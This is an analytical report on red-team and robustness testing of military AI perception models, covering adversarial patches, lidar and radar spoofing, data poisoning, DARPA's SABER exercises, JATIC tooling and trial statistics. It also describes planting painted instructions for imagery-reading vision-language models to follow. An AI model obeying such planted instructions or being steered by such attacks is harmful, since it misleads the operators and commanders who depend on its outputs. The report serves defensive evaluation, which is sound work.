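A strength of 1.0 is also hard to relate to a weather report. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), which describes a test framework for cameras that track their own position, argues that testers should state fog as visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. If visibility means the distance at which contrast falls to 2%, the β of 0.0025 in the haze example above corresponds to about 1.6 kilometres, a figure that a commander can use.

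*SLAM Adversarial Lab* also calls for testing combined conditions, such as fog with motion blur, which can do more harm together than either does alone. A model that handles haze at 1.0 and heavy vibration separately could still fail when a drone encounters both at once.

Some conditions have no matching simulation. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* pairs haze, vibration, poor focus, turbulence, noise, water droplets and extreme lighting with a tool. It lists clouds, shadows, glare, dirt on the lens and video compression faults without one, although users can apply effects from another image library through NRTK. The page doesn't list smoke or battlefield dust. Both form moving clouds with sharp edges, so an even layer of haze simulates them poorly.

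There is little field data to check these simulations against. According to *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), researchers have mostly run controlled tests on recorded data or in simulators, while studies of real driving have relied on failures that happened to occur. The same shortage affects the simulated rain and fog that Woo and Lee used in their patch tests. With even a few hundred labelled frames from real haze, a tester could check whether the model's score falls where the curve predicts.

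### Would an enemy bother with optimised attacks?

RAND's Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimised attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because an enemy often has cheaper methods that work better. They examined a case in which one side uses cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable vehicle.

RAND's camera evidence appears to come from the same desert Jeep test that Hartnett and colleagues reported, so it isn't separate confirmation. RAND also reports that the patches disturbed the bounding box around the Jeep at about 100 feet (30 metres) but lost their effect above that height. The researchers estimate that at real surveillance distances a patch might have to be as large as a football field, which could suit a fixed site but not a truck. They also calculate that a patch with a 99% success rate would still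 expose a vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. This calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which favours the defender.

Adding a simulated reflector about 30 centimetres wide at the centre of each vehicle in radar images reduced the detector's mean average precision from 57% to 32%. Reflectors at random places in the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56%. An enemy who used reflectors would therefore gain a temporary advantage, but would also mark his vehicles with bright spots. An enemy with a transmitter that could insert false echoes into the radar image could fool the analyst as well as the model, so he would have little reason to target the model alone.

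The audio test is the most direct evidence for crude methods, but it shows only that crude distortion can beat an optimised attack aimed at the wrong model. A model that identifies speakers was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under the optimised attack, 56% with added static and 32% at a reduced sampling rate. The researchers had designed the optimised attack to fool a model that transcribes speech, and in their own digital tests it fooled its intended target every time.

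The main counterargument is that optimised attacks get easier as models spread. Armed forces share models with allies, build them from public designs and lose drones that carry them, and an enemy can practise on each copy. He needs to compute a pattern only once. If he already prints camouflage nets, adding the pattern may cost little extra, and he could use both methods together.

In RAND's own experiment, an attack with full knowledge of the model cut a small image classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attack without the model's design or training data still cut it to 18%. On this evidence, the threat is serious even when the model is secret, and capturing the model adds little to it. However, the test used tiny pictures of everyday objects and let the attacker edit every pixel. In the radar study by Peng and colleagues, attacks lost most of their success when moved to another network,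 so capturing the model could help an attacker far more there.

A defender who learns of a theft can switch to another model. To prepare spares, RAND trained three models on a third of the training data each, but all three were more vulnerable to black-box attacks than one model trained on all of it. The researchers had more confidence in responding quickly. They considered it easy to retrain a model against an attack once the defender discovers it, and a software update might take only hours. But discovering an attack is difficult, because one that hides a vehicle leaves nothing on the screen to investigate.

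The 2022 verdict may not last, because lidar researchers went from slow vehicles at close range to a car at 60 km/h within a few years. The patches' problem with distance is different, because better software can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. For a high-flying drone, RAND's doubts about patches still seem justified, and a buyer would probably learn more by first testing the model against poor data, netting and decoys. Testing against optimised attacks makes more sense for small drones that fly low, carry a widely shared detector and often crash behind enemy lines.

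### What the enterprise products document

The current vendors' public documentation described earlier does not mention lidar data, false echoes or comparisons between sensors. Palo Alto Networks' list of accepted inputs has no format for lidar points. Mindgard says it covers any neural network, which could in principle include a lidar detector, but it does not name a test for one.

The tools cover degraded data slightly better than spoofed sensors. Dreadnode can add noise to images and F5 can send random input, but both design these tests for language models. Neither company documents a test that applies increasing levels of haze, blur or vibration and measures how many vehicles the model misses. CalypsoAI's older VESPR Validate came much closer, with tests for weather, but buyers can't assume it is still available.

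A customer could fill part of the gap with Dreadnode's custom targets. The connecting function could pass each frame through NRTK before the detector receives it, and a custom rule could count the missed trucks. But NRTK already works with a shared interface for evaluating image classifiers and object detectors, so Dreadnode would mainly add record-keeping.

Covering lidar spoofing would take more development. A vendor could alter recorded points according to the limits Sato and colleagues measured, such as placement errors of about 10 centimetres within a frame and 35 centimetres between frames. They used mathematical models of this kind to test several detectors and published their data and code. The simulation would show how a detector responds to false points, but the buyer would still need a laser and the actual lidar to find out whether an attacker could inject them.

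## How do defence programmes test these models?

The US Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) gives military testers software for checking vision models on recorded images. Another US programme, DARPA's SABER, pays teams to attack a self-driving vehicle and a drone in the field. JATIC's tools are closer to an attack-simulation product because an engineer can run them at a desk. SABER also needs printers, transmitters, hackers and a test range.

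### JATIC and its common interface

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs JATIC, gave it a narrow scope. The office originally asked software companies only for tools to test image classification and object detection, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO issues JATIC T&E software challenge*. It also chose to test models and leave whole systems to others. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) explains that a tool for testing models can serve many missions, while later stages of testing require knowledge of each mission.

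JATIC's tools work together through MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering), a set of rules for how the parts of a test exchange data. MAITE (2025) defines five kinds of part. In a test of a truck detector, they would work in this order:

1. The dataset supplies each picture with its target (the correct boxes and labels) and any metadata, such as the drone's altitude.
2. The data loader groups the pictures into batches.
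3. The augmentation changes the pictures.
4. The model returns its boxes.
5. The metric compares those boxes with the targets.

Testers supply an attack as the augmentation. NRTK's *MAITE Interoperability* describes supplying NRTK's haze and blur the same way, so a tester can replace an optimised attack with haze without changing the rest of the test. The rules also save work when the parts come from different companies. Five detectors, four datasets and three metrics need 12 adapters, one for each part, and the tester can then run all 60 combinations.

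The attacks come from HEART, an IBM Research library. HEART is a selection of attacks from the free Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, organised by whether an attack could be carried out physically, what kind of change it makes and how much access to the model it needs. IBM added guides, records of how each test ran and an application for people who write little code. The algorithms were already public, so HEART mainly contributes the selection, the documentation and the connection to MAITE.

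### HEART's drone tutorial

The best public example of the tools in use is HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, where DoD stands for drone object detection. It follows Amelia, a fictional Defense Department engineer, as she tests a drone's detector. The introduction warns about hidden tanks, but the detector she loads has labels for everyday things, including giraffes, broccoli and toothbrushes, and none for tanks.

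Amelia takes five street scenes from VisDrone, a public set of drone pictures, and resizes each to 800 by 800 pixels. She runs the detector on them and treats the boxes with a confidence above 0.9 as the correct answers. Scored against those answers, the same detector gets a mean average precision (average precision averaged over all classes) of 1, the highest possible score.

Amelia takes this to confirm that the detector works, but she has only compared the detector with itself. It would have scored 1 even if it had missed half the trucks. The class numbers printed beside the score include those for skis, snowboards and mobile phones, so the detector apparently reported these objects in ordinary streets before any attack.

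Next, HEART applies projected gradient descent, the repeated white-box attack described earlier. Amelia limits the total change to 0.03, sets the step size to 0.01 and allows one step. The attack can therefore use at most a third of its allowance, and it lacks the repetition that makes the method strong. HEART still describes the test as the worst case, in which the enemy has access to the model. A tester who copied these settings would probably overestimate a detector's robustness.

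Even this weak attack cut the detector's mean average precision from 1 to 0.085. Many boxes disappeared from the middle of one picture, and the detector labelled signs and trucks as snowboards. Because the reference boxes came from the detector itself, the drop in precision measures how much its answers changed, not how many real trucks it missed.

As a defence, Amelia then compresses each picture as a JPEG at a quality of 25 out of 100, which removes many faint pixel changes, and the score rises from 0.085 to 0.274. But by then, the code HEART published has replaced the original reference boxes with the attacked detector's boxes. If the published figures came from that code, 0.085 measures agreement with the boxes from the clean pictures and 0.274 with the boxes from the attacked ones, so comparing them doesn't show how much the compression helped.

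The attack also doesn't account for the compression. HEART acknowledges that Amelia should ideally attack the detector and its defence together, but the software couldn't compute gradients through the compression step. The tutorial doesn't give the defended detector's score on clean pictures, where heavy compression could blur small vehicles.

The last test uses an adversarial patch, a coloured circle up to 50 pixels wide in the corner of one picture. If the frame covered 200 metres of ground, as in the earlier drone example, the circle would be up to 12.5 metres across, longer than the truck. Amelia sees missing boxes and concludes that the patch got past the compression. But the printed code designs the patch against the undefended detector, then draws the boxes from the original picture on the patched one, so it doesn't test her conclusion.

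These faults are weak evidence about the library's quality, since a tutorial is mainly meant to teach the commands and using only five pictures keeps it quick. They would matter if a contractor copied the code, changed the pictures and put the resulting numbers in a test report.

### What JATIC leaves out

All the tutorial's attacks edit stored pictures. HEART's *Overview*, a guide to making patches, gives physical feasibility as a reason to include patches in any set of tests, but Amelia never prints hers or films it with a camera. She also doesn't compare it with a control patch of the same size or use a tracker to link her five separate pictures. CDAO treats the effect on a whole system as a separate job, and advises project teams to test both the components and the integrated system. It lists JATIC as a resource for testing models.

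JATIC's documented coverage of sensors is narrow too. The how-to guides for HEART 0.7.0 cover object detection and image classification. The MAITE 0.9.2 reference page, *protocols (by AI problem)*, has ready-made definitions for the same two tasks, along with generic parts. Neither source includes radar echoes, sonar recordings or I/Q samples from a radio receiver.

An engineer could still put a greyscale radar picture through the image-classification tools, but the test would have the same limits as any other pixel attack on radar. MAITE lets developers define the type of input, so the engineer could use its generic parts for a test with I/Q data, but would have to write most of that test, as with Dreadnode's custom targets.

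In its 2024 slides, CDAO said testing was held back by a lack of tools for realistic operating conditions and the difficulty of using one tool across many platforms and missions. It also said that the Defense Department's AI testers lacked maturity and domain knowledge. Better software only partly solves that last problem, because a tester new to the field could easily accept the tutorial's perfect score as proof of a good detector.

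Staff losses may have made this worse. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported in August 2025 that senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving the CDAO since the second Trump administration began. It didn't say how many, if any, had worked on JATIC.

JATIC appears secure for now. The documentation for Checkmaite, a program for running JATIC's tests, lists JATIC's funding as running from fiscal year 2023 to 2029. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, and according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, the department said that existing programmes would continue. Buyers searching for JATIC may therefore find its newer documents under the office's new name.

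### SABER's field exercises

DARPA designed its SABER programme to find out whether attacks that work in a laboratory also work on a battlefield. The call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats published attack success rates as an upper bound, because researchers usually had full access to the model and complete control of its input. Nobody knew how close an attacker could get to those rates against a real vehicle.

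Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, compares AI security testing with cybersecurity testing in slides that share the programme's title. The Pentagon tests a system's cybersecurity in phases that end with a team attacking it as an enemy would. He argues that AI testers had not got beyond isolated searches for weaknesses, and that they lacked a test range, suitable tools, established procedures, and rules for certifying the people who carry out the attacks.

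SABER combines physical changes to the scene, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, which uses transmitted energy to disturb sensors. The attackers can link these techniques. For example, they might break into a vehicle's computer and copy its perception model, use the copy to compute a patch, print the patch on glare-resistant material, and leave it beside the route. An attack-simulation product that only sends inputs to a model could help with computing the patch.

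DARPA limits the attacks to the AI. A team may use a cyber intrusion to alter the model's weights or its sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. The team may also poison data that will later be used to retrain the model, which can make the vehicle perform well on a test range and badly somewhere else.

The programme plans one exercise against each type of vehicle. The table combines the call for bids with Bastian's slides.

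| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sensors | Optical, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar, radar | Optical, probably thermal |
| Movement | Along fairly predictable paths | In three dimensions, approaching from any direction |
| Attackers' aim | Reduce its average speed | Reduce its mission success rate |
| Expected location | Seattle area | West Point, New York |

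Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. DARPA told bidders to expect at least seven days for each experiment in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The first experiment sets a baseline using only existing tools, and the later ones use whatever the contractors have built. But the attackers will also know the vehicle better by the ninth month. Without a second team that gets the same practice but no new tools, DARPA can't fully separate the tools' contribution from the team's experience.

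The exercises will vary how much the attackers know. The call for bids rules out giving them passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors. DARPA's FAQ adds that the agency will experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Hidden-box access presumably means that the attackers can't even query the model. Comparing these levels of access could help settle how much an enemy gains by capturing a model, since the RAND and radar experiments described earlier suggest different answers.

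When one bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the attackers would need to consider several. DARPA also plans to judge the attackers by how they affect the decisions of a person supervising the system. SABER therefore addresses questions that JATIC and the commercial products mostly do not, such as whether a lidar can make up for a fooled camera, or whether a wrong box on a screen changes what an operator does.

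When another bidder asked about language models, DARPA answered that "the focus is on discriminative AI" and saw only "some relevance" in experience of attacking them. Someone with that experience would probably know how to plan an attack campaign, work with limited access and learn from failed attempts, but a library of jailbreak prompts would be of no use against a lidar.

SABER also has gaps. Neither vehicle's published sensor list includes sonar or a receiver for identifying radio emitters. A radar that helps a vehicle avoid rocks is also very different from one that images tanks from an aircraft. DARPA will share its findings with the vehicles' developers, but it isn't funding defences.

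### How SABER scores an attack

DARPA measures the attackers with a formula called AI Red Team Effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights θ show how much each quantity matters in that exercise, and in Bastian's version they sum to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack shrinks the denominator and so raises the score.

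Suppose a ground vehicle averages 20 km/h without an attack, and DARPA weights performance at 0.5 and time and cost at 0.25 each. The attacks below are invented.

| Attack | P | T | C | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle to 8 km/h | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Slows it to 8 km/h, but faster and cheaper to deliver | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| Slows it to 2 km/h at the maximum time and cost | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.8 |
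| Does nothing, instantly and for free | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth. In the table, the attackers reach the 40% target without slowing the vehicle any further. That would be a real improvement, since an enemy also cares about time and money, but readers could easily mistake the 40% for 40% more damage.

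In the last two rows, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that almost stops the vehicle. Bastian's slides include a "feasibility boundary" that might rule out useless attacks, but they don't define it. Anyone reading a SABER score should therefore ask for P, T and C separately.

The two documents also define P differently for the drone. Suppose it completes 80% of its missions normally and 20% under attack. Under the definition in the call for bids, P is 20/80, or 0.25. Bastian's slides use the failure rate as the numerator, which gives 80/80, or 1. Only the definition in the call for bids makes sense, because the one in the slides would count a very effective attack as having no effect.

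Scores are also hard to compare between exercises, because DARPA may change the weights and will use each exercise's baseline experiment to decide how to rescale time and cost. They reflect the attackers more than the vehicle. A score can rise because the team improved, even if the vehicle's vulnerability has not changed.

A week of field tests may produce few repetitions. If a drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 under attack, its success rate falls by 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 28 points. Dividing the 20 flights under attack among four levels of access would leave five for each. A desk test can run thousands of frames overnight, enough to rank many candidate attacks precisely, though under artificial conditions. Field tests can show roughly how the best few affect a mission.

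### Contractors and results

In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract. The company leads work on physical-world attacks with Scientific Systems Company, which specialises in autonomous systems. Kitware is unlikely to be the only contractor, because DARPA planned several awards for attack techniques and one for combining them into a toolkit.

Kitware also works on JATIC, and its *CDAO JATIC* lists NRTK and a toolkit for explaining a model's decisions as the company's contributions. Kitware is therefore building tools for degraded pictures in JATIC and for physical attacks in the other programme, so a buyer could reasonably ask it how well desk tests predict results in the field.

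SABER's entry conditions favoured companies with defence experience. According to DARPA, a lead bidder had to be a US organisation able to handle Secret material, with at least three key managers who were US citizens and held clearances. That would have prevented a British company such as Mindgard from leading a bid. An American vendor of attack-simulation products could have joined another company's bid without announcing it, so the lack of a press release doesn't prove that a vendor stayed out. If a vendor claims to have taken part in SABER, the buyer should ask which technique it supplied, because the programme covers both cyber intrusion tools and methods for attacking detectors.

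DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025. On that timetable, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from March to November 2026 and the drone exercise from December 2026 to August 2027. Kitware's announcement came six months after the planned start, so the dates may have slipped.

Outsiders may learn little even after the exercises end. SABER is a Secret programme, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA plans to pass its work to organisations including US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A military buyer with the right clearances may therefore be able to get results that a commercial vendor can't see.

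## How could a buyer check whether a product fits?

A buyer can turn the four tests of fit into an acceptance procedure, a trial that the product must pass before the buyer pays in full. For example, an army unit might want a tool to test the vehicle detector on a small drone. The drone flies at 60 to 120 metres and carries visible and thermal cameras. A compact model on board uses both images to draw boxes around vehicles, a tracker at the ground station links the boxes across frames, and an operator watches the screen.

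DARPA's *Semantically Aware ISR*, a call for research on surveillance drones, says that large vision-language models need more power than the smallest military drones can supply. A product that tests only those models is therefore no use for those drones.

### Describing the enemy and the data

The buyer should start by writing a page on what the enemy can do, because otherwise the vendor will assume whatever attacks are in its own library. In this example, the enemy captured a drone last year and has an old copy of the model. He can fix a panel of up to 2 by 6 metres to a truck's roof, hang netting, lay foil or run a heater. He can't alter the video link, which carries signed frames, and he doesn't know the drone's height or heading in advance. He wants to drive a truck down a road without the operator reporting it.

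Those facts set the attack's limits in metres and degrees instead of pixel values. If the thermal image is 640 pixels wide and covers 200 metres, the largest panel spans about 6 by 19 pixels. That is too few for fine detail, so the enemy can realistically use only broad warm or cold areas.

The page should also include cheap methods, such as drab paint. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models wrote software to guide a simulated drone to a vehicle. The best model's software hit a conspicuous moving vehicle on 47% of launches and a low-contrast one on 8%. That software isn't a trained military detector, but paint is cheap enough that the buyer should test it anyway.

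The tool then needs data in the format the sensor produces. Suppose the thermal camera records 16,384 levels between −20 and 140 °C, or about 0.01 °C per level. An ordinary greyscale picture has only 256 levels, so each would cover about 0.6 °C. A truck that has cooled overnight to half a degree above the road could disappear in the conversion, and the tool would report a weakness the drone doesn't have.

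The buyer can catch most such errors before running any attack by sending 100 recorded pairs of visible and thermal frames through the tool unchanged and comparing the resulting boxes with those from the detector alone. If the boxes differ, the tool has probably resized, compressed or mismatched the frames. The buyer should also check that an attack changes both frames consistently. Foil on the roof, for example, has to appear in the same place in both.

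### Planting faults for the tool to find

If a tool finds no weaknesses in a detector, the detector may be good or the tool may not work. To find out which, the buyer can test the tool on copies of the detector with deliberately added faults.

The easiest altered copy of the detector to make is one that never returns any boxes. A buyer can test a tool on it in an afternoon, and the tool fails if it reports that copy as resistant to attack. Other copies need some retraining. One might ignore any truck with a blue square on its roof, another might lose trucks when the thermal contrast drops below two degrees, and a third might work well on single frames but feed a tracker that drops a vehicle after one missed box. The buyer should include some unaltered copies to count false alarms, and should not tell the vendor which copies were altered until the results are in.

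A test with ten planted faults can reveal a useless tool, but it is too small to measure a good tool's detection rate precisely. If the tool finds eight of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%. If it finds 24 of 30, the interval narrows to about 61% to 92%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, so the buyer should treat the result as optimistic.

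### Controls and repeat flights

The patch experiments showed that every attack needs a control of the same size. For the visible camera, a random pattern or an ordinary marking will do. For the thermal camera, the control should be a plain panel made of one of the attack's materials. The buyer also films the truck with nothing on it.

Comparing two miss rates takes more trials than many buyers expect. If the operator's true miss rate for trucks is 30% with the attack panel and 10% with the control, the buyer needs about 60 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the buyer needs about 200 of each.

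The buyer can't print and film every attack the tool finds, so they need to choose a sample. Testing only the highest-scoring attacks would show whether those work, but not whether the tool had scored a dangerous attack too low. A sample of 12 might include the six highest-scoring attacks, three from the middle and three that the tool rated harmless. If one of the "harmless" panels hides the truck, the digital scores are a poor guide to how attacks perform in the field.

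The flights should take place in conditions like those the unit expects. DefenseScoop's *How soldiers wrestled with drones in the Mojave Desert* (2026) describes an Army trial in July where scouts expected more than 100 °F (38 °C) by the afternoon and had to wipe off fine, clinging dust. Hot ground can reduce a truck's thermal contrast, and dust on a lens blurs the picture, so a test on a mild morning with clean cameras would miss both problems. Anthropic, whose drone trials were entirely simulated, says that nothing replaces hardware testing for engineering that must work on a battlefield.

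### How many trials are enough?

The calculation behind Shrestha and colleagues' upper bound for 21 failed attempts works for any number of independent trials, n. If none succeeds, the upper bound p on the attack's true success rate, at 95% confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 trials, p is 0.095, so a buyer who sees no successes can say only that the true rate is probably below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trials, again with no successes. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bounds.

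Any success raises the number needed. The table gives the smallest number of independent trials that supports each bound.

| Upper bound on the attack's true success rate | No successes | One success | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Before the first flight, the buyer should set the number of trials and the number of successes that would mean rejection. A team that keeps flying until the results look acceptable will eventually get acceptable results by luck.

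Frames from one video are not independent trials. In consecutive frames, the truck, panel, sunlight and viewing angle are almost the same, so a detector that finds the truck in one frame will usually find it in the next. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames in each video, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same video. Suppose the drone makes ten passes and records 900 frames on each. With a correlation of 0.5, the 9,000 frames are worth about 20 independent trials. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 99.

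If a run had no successes, treating all 9,000 frames as independent would give a bound of 0.03%, while counting the ten passes gives 26%. Each trial should therefore be a whole pass, with a new height, heading and time of day, and preferably a different truck. Even 300 passes over one truck in one field would provide little evidence about other trucks in other places.

Published totals need the same care. Anthropic reports 540 simulated launches for each model, but these come from 45 trials of 12 launches each, and the model keeps revising the same code throughout a trial. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models answer questions about drone pictures, uses 35,491 question records from ten scenes. That many questions can show which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, but ten scenes are a small sample of the world's terrain.

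At 15 minutes a pass, 299 passes take about 75 hours of flying, and adding a control doubles that. Most buyers will have to settle for a bound of 5% or 10% from physical tests. They can use the tool to search many more cases digitally, provided that the recordings also come from many separate places and days.

### Measuring what reaches the operator

The buyer should record three results for each pass: the share of frames in which the detector missed the truck, whether the tracker lost it, and whether the operator reported it in time. For example, an attack panel might make the detector miss the truck in 60% of frames, while the tracker loses it on only six of 30 passes. If the operator still spots the truck in the video on four of those six, the attack gets it past the operator only twice.

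Two misses in 30 passes would still not satisfy a buyer who set a 10% limit, because the true miss rate could be as high as about 20%. The unit would need at least 61 passes with no more than two misses.

Operators behave differently when they know a trial is about hidden trucks, so most of the recordings they are given should be ordinary passes without an attack. The trial should also count false tracks, which waste operators' time, as decoys do. Questionnaires can record the strain on operators, and *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) cites two standard ones, NASA-TLX for workload and UMUX-LITE for usability.

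In satellite work, a missed detection can keep an image from ever reaching a person. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) says computer vision helps analysts know which images to look at, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. A trial should give analysts the same filtered queue they would get at work, because showing every image to every analyst would hide this effect of missed detections.

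### Coverage by type of model

The table applies the four tests to the enterprise products now on sale. "Documented" means at least one vendor's public pages describe the function for that type of model. "Adaptable" means a customer could add the function with a documented custom connection, published methods and moderate engineering.

| Type of model | Accepts the data | Simulates an attack the enemy could deliver | Covers degraded data | Measures the effect on the whole system |
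|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text assistants | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented |
| Vision-language models that read imagery | Documented | Adaptable | Adaptable | Adaptable |
| Photographic detectors | Adaptable | Adaptable | Adaptable | Adaptable |
| Radar | Adaptable | No public evidence | Adaptable | No public evidence |
| Sonar | Adaptable | No public evidence | Adaptable | No public evidence |
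| Radio signals | Adaptable | Adaptable | Adaptable | No public evidence |
| Fused systems | Adaptable | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

Most of the "adaptable" cells depend on Dreadnode's custom targets and scoring rules. The effort required also varies widely among cells with that label. Blurring a drone frame takes a few lines of code, while testing a radio model properly requires measurements of the path between two antennas. For text assistants, "the whole system" means an agent's tools and memory, not the decision of the person who reads the answer.

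The row with the fewest entries covers equipment already in use. According to Joint Base San Antonio, a US military base, American forces use interceptors and strike drones that combine computer vision with radio sensing and leave decisions about lethal force to a person. The drone in the hypothetical purchase also belongs partly in that row, because its detector uses data from two sensors.

### Vision-language models in imagery analysis

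The second row of the table matters more as armed forces start to query images in ordinary language. In February 2026, the satellite-imagery company Vantor (2026) announced that it could run Google's Earth AI imagery models on classified government networks with no outside connection. One model finds objects that the user describes in text, without prior training on those objects. Google Research's *Google Earth AI* gives "find all flooded roads" as a sample request. The announcement shows that the product is available but doesn't establish that any particular military unit uses it.

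US special operations planners used software from the company Danti to work through commercial optical and radar imagery during the exercise Trojan Footprint 26, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*. Danti supplied this account and didn't specify in it whether its AI agents read the images themselves or worked from labels that other software had produced.

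Reports about Anthropic's model Claude come closest to describing combat use, but they are vague about imagery. Axios reported in *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic* that the US military had used Claude to analyse "satellite imagery or intelligence". Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to identify targets during strikes on Iran, but doesn't mention imagery. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, notes that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System combines satellite imagery and sensor data with a language-model interface, and infers that analysts very probably used Claude to find patterns. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted in March that the Pentagon hadn't clarified how it used the model.

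Research suggests the same. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), which *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites, tests how well CLIP models, which match pictures to text, classify partly hidden military vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) trains a model to write captions for the MSTAR radar images, a first step towards answering questions about them. *RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark for rare objects in aerial and satellite pictures, has authors at China's National University of Defense Technology.

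Most of the documented work still uses conventional detection. Markham (2026) told Congress in *National Security Space Programs* that NGA's Maven programme, which includes automatic object detection, produces millions of detections and has over 30,000 active users. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes generative models as a way to add reasoning and search to that work.

Enterprise products could test for some of the new risks. For example, an enemy might paint a false label or an instruction on a warehouse roof, hoping the model will read it. In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a letter seven pixels high would be 2.1 metres tall, small enough to fit on the roof. Palo Alto Networks' image mode already puts written requests into pictures, so a vendor would mainly have to place the words in a realistic scene and shrink them to the right size.

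The scoring would need a bigger change, because a military buyer usually wants the model to comply and to be right. For *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, asked general-purpose models to find people and targets in drone and satellite pictures. The models usually complied, which Vals AI counted as a safety failure. It did not specifically evaluate how accurately they identified targets. A product that scores refusals could rate a model that refuses to look for trucks above one that finds them all.

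### Is an enterprise tool worth adapting?

A buyer who adapts an enterprise tool gets its scheduling, attack search, records and reports, and can repeat tests whenever the supplier retrains the model. A vendor that works with language models may also be good at explaining failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* uses vision-language models to find conditions in which a classifier fails systematically, and a similar feature could show the drone unit that most of its missed trucks were in shadow or under trees.

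However, the tool lacks signal models for thermal panels, radar reflectors and underwater sound. The vendor may also have no range for test flights and no access to classified reports on an enemy's netting, decoys or jammers. The buyer could supply all of this, but would then be doing the hardest work while still paying for the product.

Whether adapting a product is worthwhile probably depends mainly on how often the buyer will test. If an adapter, a scoring rule and a thermal model take 60 days of engineering and cut each later test from five days to one, the buyer would recover that time after 15 tests. That would take more than seven years for a unit with one detector that it retrains twice a year, but only a month for an agency that tests 15 models a month.

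An enterprise product also has to save time compared with the free JATIC tools. The case for adapting one is stronger when the buyer also has to test chatbots and imagery assistants and wants one set of records for all its tests.

A cautious buyer can split the contract into stages. The first payment would cover the unchanged-frame check and the planted-fault test, and only a tool that passed both would go on to the flights.

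### How a clean report misleads

A report with no successful attacks lowers the chance that the detector has a serious weakness, but how much depends on how often the tool finds such weaknesses. Suppose 30% of detectors of this type have one, and the tool finds 40% of them and raises no false alarms. Out of 100 detectors, the tool would catch 12 of the 30 with a serious weakness and pass the other 18 along with the 70 that have none. A detector that passed would still have about a 20% chance (18 in 88) of a serious weakness.

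If the tool found 90% of weaknesses, a clean report would lower the chance of a weakness from 30% to about 4%. If the tool couldn't test the relevant attack, the chance would stay at 30%, although the report would look the same. The share of planted faults the tool finds gives the buyer a rough estimate of its detection rate, and without one nobody can tell how much a clean report lowers the chance of a weakness.

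A clean report can do damage by leading a commander to cancel flight trials, send fewer people to watch the video, or trust the detector when it shows an empty road. Developers may also train the detector against the tool's attack library until every attack in it fails, which raises the score more than it improves the detector. Holding back a few attacks from the developers makes this easier to notice.

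The report should therefore list what the tester left out as prominently as the tests the detector passed. For the drone, that might read: "Not tested: heights above 120 metres, smoke, heaters, attacks on the tracker." NGA could put this list in its standard model card, a short document that describes a model. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has accredited two imagery models under formal criteria that include such a card. The card should also name the exact version of the model, the cameras and the tracker, because retraining the detector or changing a lens can invalidate the old result.
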